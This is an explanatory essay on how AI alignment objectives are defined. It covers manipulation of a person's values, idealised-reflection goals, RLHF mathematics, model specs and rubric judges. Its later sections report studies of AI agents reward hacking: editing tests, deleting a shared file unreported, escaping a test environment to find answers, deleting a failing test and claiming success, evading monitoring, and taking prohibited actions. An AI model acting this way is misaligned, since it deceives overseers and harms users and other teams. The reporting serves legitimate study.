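R leaves her alone if her initial values count, and influences her if her final values count. If each evening is scored by the values she has at the time, R influences her only when it plans at least three evenings ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this last result for a person who has two possible sets of values and cannot undo the change from one to the other. They show that if her average reward after the change is higher than any she could get without it, scoring each moment by her current values favours influence when R plans far enough ahead.

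Suppose the pastime is watching conspiracy videos. Scoring by final values rewards R for manipulating H, and so does moment-by-moment scoring over three or more evenings. Scoring by initial values prevents the manipulation. But if the pastime is playing the violin, the numbers could be exactly the same, and scoring by initial values then blocks legitimate growth. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with another example, in which a different story about the same mathematical model can make the influence seem desirable. R therefore can't determine from the ratings alone which changes are legitimate.

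Serving a person's initial values can also lock her into them. If R first learns H's values when she is already hooked on the videos, it will keep her hooked, and will draw her back if she loses interest. An assistant that serves initial values may also still influence people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The assistant encourages him to become one, and keeps him at it when he turns out to dislike the life.

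Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to moment-by-moment scoring, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Shortening the horizon over which these systems count clicks removes the incentive to manipulate users slowly, but it can create an incentive to show clickbait, which gets more clicks today and loses users' trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare five more rules:

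| Rule | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Score by the values H would have had without R | R cannot help her improve on them, and it may still push someone like Derek into a life he will dislike |
| Score moment by moment, but require that her values develop as they would without R | R may be able to do little more than nothing |
| Consider only the next step | R is less capable and may still use clickbait |
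| Score by one privileged set of values | Somebody has to choose the set, and R may still lead her away from it |
| Act only if every set of values she could come to have rates the result at least as highly as R doing nothing | If those values disagree enough, R can only do nothing |

All of these rules except the privileged set leave H with her book, whether the alternative is the violin or the videos. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any rule gives a definitive answer, but they point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

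Asking H what she wants doesn't remove the problem, because R can influence her answers. For example, Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, notes that R could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or use leading or ambiguous questions. Requiring her consent may fail too. Spizzirri describes an assistant that builds emotional rapport with its users because trusting users are easier to assist. These users then explicitly approve things they would have refused without that relationship.

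### What she would want on reflection

One candidate for the privileged set is what people would want after thinking it through. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would act on those wishes where they agree. This leaves room for growth, because H's present values are only the starting point. It should also remove the reward for manipulation, since getting H hooked on videos doesn't change what she would have concluded under better conditions.

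Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* writes the idea for a single person as a utility function:

U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The formula is only as precise as its description of that process. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to describe one exactly. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to find the right values instead of specifying the values. The construction has five steps:

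1. Take detailed data on one person's brain. Define B as the model of the brain that an exhaustive search would find to explain those data.
2. Define T, an ideal computer with unlimited time and memory. The rules of an ordinary programming language are enough for this.
3. Let B use T in a hypothetical world. B can write any program and read the results. It might first create a pleasant place to work, then a community of colleagues, made from copies of itself or simulations of other people. Together they can reflect for as long as they like.
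4. Have them output a single number, U. Before choosing it, they can use T to simulate R and work out what it does, so U can serve as a mark for R's conduct.
5. Give R the goal of making U as high as possible.

Nobody has to run any of this. If R can predict that B's community would score curing a disease at 0.9 and seizing power at 0.1, it has a reason to cure the disease. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but hard to compute. Christiano thought the construction was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution.

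### Testing the construction

B's reflection may not converge on anything. In the forum discussion *formalizing value extrapolation*, one reader objects that B has to build its surroundings from scratch, so small early decisions could shape all the later ones. With unlimited computing power, B could also entertain itself indefinitely and never produce an answer. Christiano accepts that the process might change B's values. For instance, B would soon realise that it was in a hypothetical situation and might then change its mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

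The order of arguments could also matter. Suppose one argument convinces B that thought experiments prove nothing, and another uses a thought experiment to show that animals' pain matters as much as people's. If B hears them in that order, it dismisses the second. If it hears the argument about animals first, it may spend years caring for them and no longer need a thought experiment to believe that their pain matters by the time it hears the other argument.

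Cailloux and Meinard (2019), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, define a person's considered view by her stance towards arguments and counter-arguments. One could go further and count only the conclusions that B would reach whatever the order of the arguments. This would leave the question about animals open, but the fourth step requires a number.

Somebody also has to set the procedure. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* lists four choices: whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Hungry people are less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but a B that had never been hungry might have less sympathy for people who are. If B turned out to be selfish, it could direct R to serve the simulated community instead of living people. Modeling several people would reduce the dependence on one brain, but the designers would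 then have to decide how to combine the resulting conclusions.

R also has a reason to influence its judges. B's community can study R before choosing U, so R may behave in ways that lead the community to adopt an easy standard. A participant in the discussion replies that R's conduct should affect only its score, and that the community should choose the standard without R's influence. But the definition doesn't require B to follow this advice.

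The definition doesn't require R to compute U exactly, but R must predict U well enough to act. One reader tests this by replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. An exhaustive search could still recover the data, so U would be the same number. People who knew where the code came from could still say that torture would probably lower U, but R couldn't work that out from the formula.

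Christiano had suggested that R could use people's models of one another, or ask people directly. The reader who devised the hash test doubts that either would work. R would first need a usable model of a person, which might take more computing power than it had at the start, and people could hardly answer its questions about torture without knowing how to define torture formally. *The formal goal is a pointer* argues that a formula needs only to point to human values, because a capable AI will learn what they are as it learns about the world. This answers the objection that nobody can compute U, but it doesn't explain what R would do before it understood U, when it might seize resources to work out what its goal is. People also couldn't check R's estimate of U against the true value.

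Later proposals are easier to approximate. *Implementing our considered judgment* defines a person's considered judgment on a question as the answer she would give after a few days' work, with access to an oracle that reports her considered judgment on any other question. *Humans Consulting HCH* replaces the oracle with a machine that imitates how she would answer if she could consult another such machine, and so on without end. It calls this the best precise model of a person's enlightened judgment so far, though a problematic one.

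In practice, engineers would have to cut the chain off somewhere. If each copy asks ten questions and the chain stops after five rounds, the answer requires 111,111 copies. The choice of where to stop could also affect the result. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* states a related goal mathematically, based on the answer a person would have given if asked a different question.

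### Governing the change itself

Kanwal and Tran propose that alignment should govern how people's preferences change, without assuming a fixed set at the start or the end. In Constructive Alignment, θ_t is H's preference state at time t. It has several layers, from momentary wants through goals and identity to abstract values. The model also tracks her beliefs, b_t, and separates R's action, a_t, from the design of the interaction, m_t, such as how an app frames her options. All of these affect what she wants next. The objective is then:

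maximise E[estimated well-being over the whole trajectory], subject to limits on how R changes H

True well-being includes both how well her life goes and how far it satisfies her preferences. R can't observe it directly, so the estimate is still a proxy. Four of the limits have formulas, and they treat the violin and the conspiracy videos differently:

| What R must limit | How the formula measures it | Violin | Conspiracy videos |
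|---|---|---|---|
| Inner conflict | Disagreement between the layers of her preferences, added up over time | May rise while she is learning | May be low once every layer has changed |
| Later regret | Her dissatisfaction with the whole trajectory, judged by her final preferences | Low | Low, if the change lasts |
| Influence | The distance between her preferences with R and under a baseline policy | Depends on the baseline | Depends on the baseline |
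| False belief | Factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences, which must not increase | No increase | Increases |

The limit on regret doesn't prevent successful manipulation, because H judges the manipulation after it has changed her. The limit on false belief rules out the videos, but it wouldn't rule out a pastime that changed her preferences without misinforming her, such as gambling with clearly stated odds.

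Much therefore depends on the limit on influence. Kanwal and Tran cap both H's distance from a baseline at any one moment and the total distance over time. They describe the first cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula measures how far H is from the baseline, however slowly she got there. Suppose the baseline is leaving her alone, and the cap is 2 points on her rating of the violin. R could then never bring her from −3 to 10, even over twenty years. If the baseline is instead a good violin teacher who would have changed her preferences just as much, the distance is zero and R may make the change. Whether a change counts as growth or manipulation therefore depends largely on the choice of baseline.

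Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They leave the baseline, the distances and the size of every limit to later research. Under their fifth condition, which has no formula yet, R should favour keeping H's options open more strongly when it is less certain about her preferences. Those options include her ability to change her beliefs and values.

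*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), which describes itself as highly speculative, applies a similar idea to society. It would give an AI a constitution rather than a final account of the good. The constitution would preserve the people and institutions needed for moral philosophy to keep developing, and guarantee a minimum of welfare to every existing being whose welfare matters. Part of the target would still have to stay fixed, because otherwise the AI could meet the guarantee by persuading people to expect less.

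## What objectives are language models trained on now?

Developers need a score for every answer a language model gives in training, so they can't train it on what people would want after ideal reflection. That score usually comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's choices between answers into a reward.

### From pairwise choices to a policy

A language model first learns to predict how text continues, and then to imitate example answers. RLHF comes next and has two steps. In the first, raters see a prompt x with two answers, y and y′, and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward function r to these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the noisy-choice model for two options:

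P(y preferred to y′) = exp(r(x, y)) ÷ [ exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′)) ]

The fitted r is the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. If raters pick y over the other response 73 per cent of the time, the fitted reward for y is higher by about 1. The formula has no β because the scale of r already includes it.

In the second step, developers train the model to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ × D(π ‖ π₀)

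π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the starting model. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that π gives. It is zero when π and π₀ are the same, and it grows as π gives more of the answers that π₀ rarely gives. Since λ multiplies the penalty, a lower λ means stronger optimisation, the reverse of its role in Goldilocks' law.

A little algebra gives the best policy for a single prompt. Define

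π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = λ ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ ln Z. If we put this in place of r, the objective becomes

λ ln Z − λ × D(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and a divergence is never negative. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

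Suppose two answers start equally likely and differ in reward by 1:

| λ | How often the trained model gives the better answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% |

At λ = 1, the model picks the better answer exactly as often as the raters did. At λ = 0.1, it almost never picks an answer that won 27 per cent of comparisons, so λ also affects how much of a minority view remains after training.

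The starting model partly protects against errors in r. At λ = 0.1, an answer that starts out a million times rarer than another needs a reward lead of about 1.4 to become equally common. But if r overrates it enough to give it a lead of 2, it becomes almost 500 times as common. The optimiser in the railway example followed the same rule, with k = 1/λ.

Developers can also use direct preference optimisation, which doesn't need a separate reward function. The Z term cancels when they subtract one answer's reward from another's, so they can substitute λ ln(π/π₀) for the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and train the model directly on the choices. They still need the same comparisons.

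### What the formula leaves to the raters

RLHF gives some answer to each of the seven questions that an alignment objective raises, though often only by default:

| Blank | What RLHF puts there | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| What U ranges over | An answer, given its prompt | What happens when somebody acts on the answer |
| Whether one number suffices | Yes, r | How a rater should weigh tact against accuracy |
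| Whose values | The raters' | Who the raters should be |
| On what evidence | Choices between two answers | Anything the raters can't see or check |
| Combined how | One reward fitted to everyone's choices, which amounts to a Borda count | Whether that is fair |
| At what time | The moment of rating | Whether the person would still agree later |
| Optimised how hard | As hard as λ and π₀ allow | What λ should be |

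The objective depends mostly on what "better" means, and the raters decide that. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* quotes the researchers who applied RLHF to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, acknowledging that the model learned what their own raters and fellow researchers preferred, not human values in general.

### Documents that describe the intended behaviour

Developers now also write down what they want from their models. OpenAI published a first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, with a "chain of command" for reconciling conflicting instructions. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and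 beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI did this because more capable models take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address.

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

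The Spec covers, in prose, several of the things a mathematical objective would have to specify. One is whose values count: OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. The model is not supposed to maximise human welfare. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously, because otherwise OpenAI would have to decide moral questions very broadly. The Spec also makes support for correction and shutdown a separate requirement, as Benavoli and colleagues recommend, so it doesn't depend on the model being uncertain about what people want.

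The Spec also addresses what a user might want on reflection. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise this with her, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. In terms of Gabriel's six targets, this is a compromise between serving her intentions and her informed preferences.

Care is the value closest to compassion. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant norms and doing reliable work. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI played down earlier passages on kindness and loving humanity as if they were matters of style.

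### From a sentence to a reward

A document has no effect on training until somebody turns it into examples or scores. For the passage about the email, a developer could do this in four steps:

1. Collect or generate prompts to which the passage applies, such as a request to send an angry email to a landlord.
2. Have the model write several replies to each prompt.
3. Give a second model, the judge, the passage and the replies, and have it compare or mark them.
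4. Use the judge's verdicts to compute r, and train the model as before.

Anthropic introduced a method of this kind, constitutional AI, in 2022. A model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. A model then chooses between pairs of answers according to a principle, and its choices replace human ones in the Bradley–Terry fit. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in 2024, the model also learns to reason about the text of the rules before it answers, and a judge with access to the rules scores the result.

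The judge can also use a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Suppose a developer writes this one for the email:

| Criterion | Points | Sends it at once | Mentions tomorrow's rent talks and asks whether to send it now | Sends a milder version without telling her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises a consequence she may have missed | +3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Leaves the decision to her | +4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
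| Changes her words secretly | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Total | | 4 | 7 | −5 |

Dividing the points by the maximum of 7 gives rewards of about 0.57, 1 and −0.71. If the three replies start equally likely and λ is 0.1, the trained model gives the second reply 98.6 per cent of the time. If the developer also deducts 4 points for delaying a clear request, the second reply falls to 3 points and the trained model sends the email at once 81 per cent of the time. Both rubrics fit the passage, which tells the model to raise such considerations "when appropriate", so the points determine when raising them counts as appropriate.

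For code and mathematics, a program can often compute the reward, for example 1 if an answer passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. No judge has to interpret anything, but the tests are still a proxy. Suppose the model sometimes solves a task honestly and sometimes cheats, for instance by editing the tests. With λ = 0.1, training has this effect:

| | Easier task: before → after | Harder task: before → after |
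|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 10% → 90.9% | 0.1% → 9.1% |
| Cheat that passes | 1% → 9.1% | 1% → 90.5% |
| Failure | 89% → 0.04% | 98.9% → 0.4% |

Training multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. It removes failures without changing the ratio of cheats to honest solutions, so the model ends up mostly cheating on tasks where honest success was rare. Developers can give a reward of 0 to cheats they detect. But if one tenth of the cheating attempts are of a kind that nobody detects, honest solutions and undetected cheats each end up as about 49 per cent of answers on the harder task.

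### How closely do trained models match the stated aim?

Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test for it. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

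Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's share of runs with cheating, averaged over the scenarios. The selection below adds figures from Faisal and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
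| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so the gap shows that training capable agents does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating. OpenAI's own tests also show a large improvement. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

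These rates depend heavily on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Among those that had seen an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. A model's score when it works alone may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team.

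An average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A rate of 4 per cent over 25 scenarios could come from a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others, or from one that cheats in 4 per cent of runs in every scenario. Developers could fix the first problem by changing one kind of training task, but the second would be harder to trace.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success and severe evasion of monitoring, each in about 2 per cent of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent failed to convert one of a set of tests, deleted it, and then announced that it had converted the set.

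A high rate shows that a model's behaviour misses the stated aim, but doesn't show why. The reward may have favoured cheats, or it may have been right and the model learned it badly. A low rate could mean that the model is following people's intentions, avoiding only the cheats its developers know how to penalise, or behaving well because it suspects a test. A model's objective therefore can't be identified from its behaviour, and the same is true of H's.

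Better tests can narrow the possibilities. Efroni plants cheats that a program can reliably detect in tasks, and examines whether a warning also prevents cheats that it doesn't mention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on obeying restrictions, deception about code, and metagaming, in which a model reasons about how developers will test or grade it.

The Spec also covers more than cheating. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec as updated in October, and the company is exploring new training methods.

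### Does a capable reader make formulas unnecessary?

As the post about coffee pointed out, a goal stated in English needs a machine that can interpret and pursue it. Language models can now do much of the interpreting. They can apply "leave the decision to her" to an email, a medical form or a lease, without anyone defining a decision in terms of pixels or atoms. Prose can also cover considerations that the designers of a formula would have left out, and such omissions caused much of the damage in the proxy results. On this view, developers should work on clear documents and capable models instead of looking for the function U.

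But a model can understand a rule and still break it. Britain's AI Security Institute had a model review the reasoning and actions of five other models in cybersecurity tests, and counted any action that went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule as cheating. All five cheated. The institute treats its results as lower bounds, because the reviewing model may miss some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the example of GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. When the institute asked models afterwards about their cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

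The other objection is that the judge is left to set the exchange rate between values. Suppose a model has to decide whether to recommend sedation for Ann, who is in pain and hasn't said what she wants. Care counts in favour and human agency against, and the Spec has nothing like the κ that set the exchange rate between them in the formula for compassion. If developers train on such cases, the judge has to prefer one answer, and its preferences imply a rate that nobody wrote down. Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, and criticises many of the Spec's new examples because several considerations already point to the same answer. Such examples don't teach a model or a judge how to decide hard cases.

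The second position is therefore closer to the truth about current training. The objective is still a number minus a penalty. The number depends on the judge, its instructions, the rubric and the choice of prompts as well as on the document, so two companies could publish the same document and train their models on different objectives. Strong optimisation will also favour answers that the judge overrates, just as it favours answers that raters overrate. Prose is still better than a short formula, because a judge that reads a document well will make fewer and less extreme errors than a function that omits most of what people care about. Developers can also find some of the hidden exchange rates by testing the judge on variants of Ann's case.

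### Whose judgement is left?

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, published in August 2026, questions whether the research behind these methods has a clear target. It reviews 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91 per cent didn't identify whose values they meant. Only 29 papers gave the number of raters, which was usually below 100.

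Some of these figures are less certain than they look. The readers agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defines values, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.22. They also started from four well-known papers on training with human feedback and collected papers that cite them, so the papers they found were likely to rely on preferences. The sample ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover the newer behaviour documents, which at least state whose instructions take priority.

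The paper's warning about judges applies more directly to current practice. It describes a trend towards "alignment without humans", in which models replace raters because people are expensive, slow or unreliable. A human rater who disagrees with the developer about what makes a good answer still affects the reward through her choices. When a model judges instead, people outside the company lose that influence unless someone consults them about the document or the rubric.

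Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with assistance games. They argue that RLHF rewards an assistant for fooling its raters, and discourages it from asking questions because raters judge single replies. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. Guessing correctly is worth 10 to the user, guessing wrongly is worth 0, and asking first is worth 9 because it takes time. Guessing is then worth 5 on average, so asking is better over the whole conversation. But a rater who compares only the first replies may well prefer a finished piece of work to a question.

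In an assistance game, the reward depends on the user's hidden goal θ and on the whole interaction, so the assistant gains nothing by falsely appearing to succeed. For a coding assistant, θ could include tests that the finished program should pass. This works in training if a simulated user has a known goal and a program can check the result exactly, as in the Minecraft experiment. For other goals, developers would again need a judge, which the assistant could learn to fool. Assistance games would therefore correct the incentive against asking questions more reliably than the incentive to deceive.
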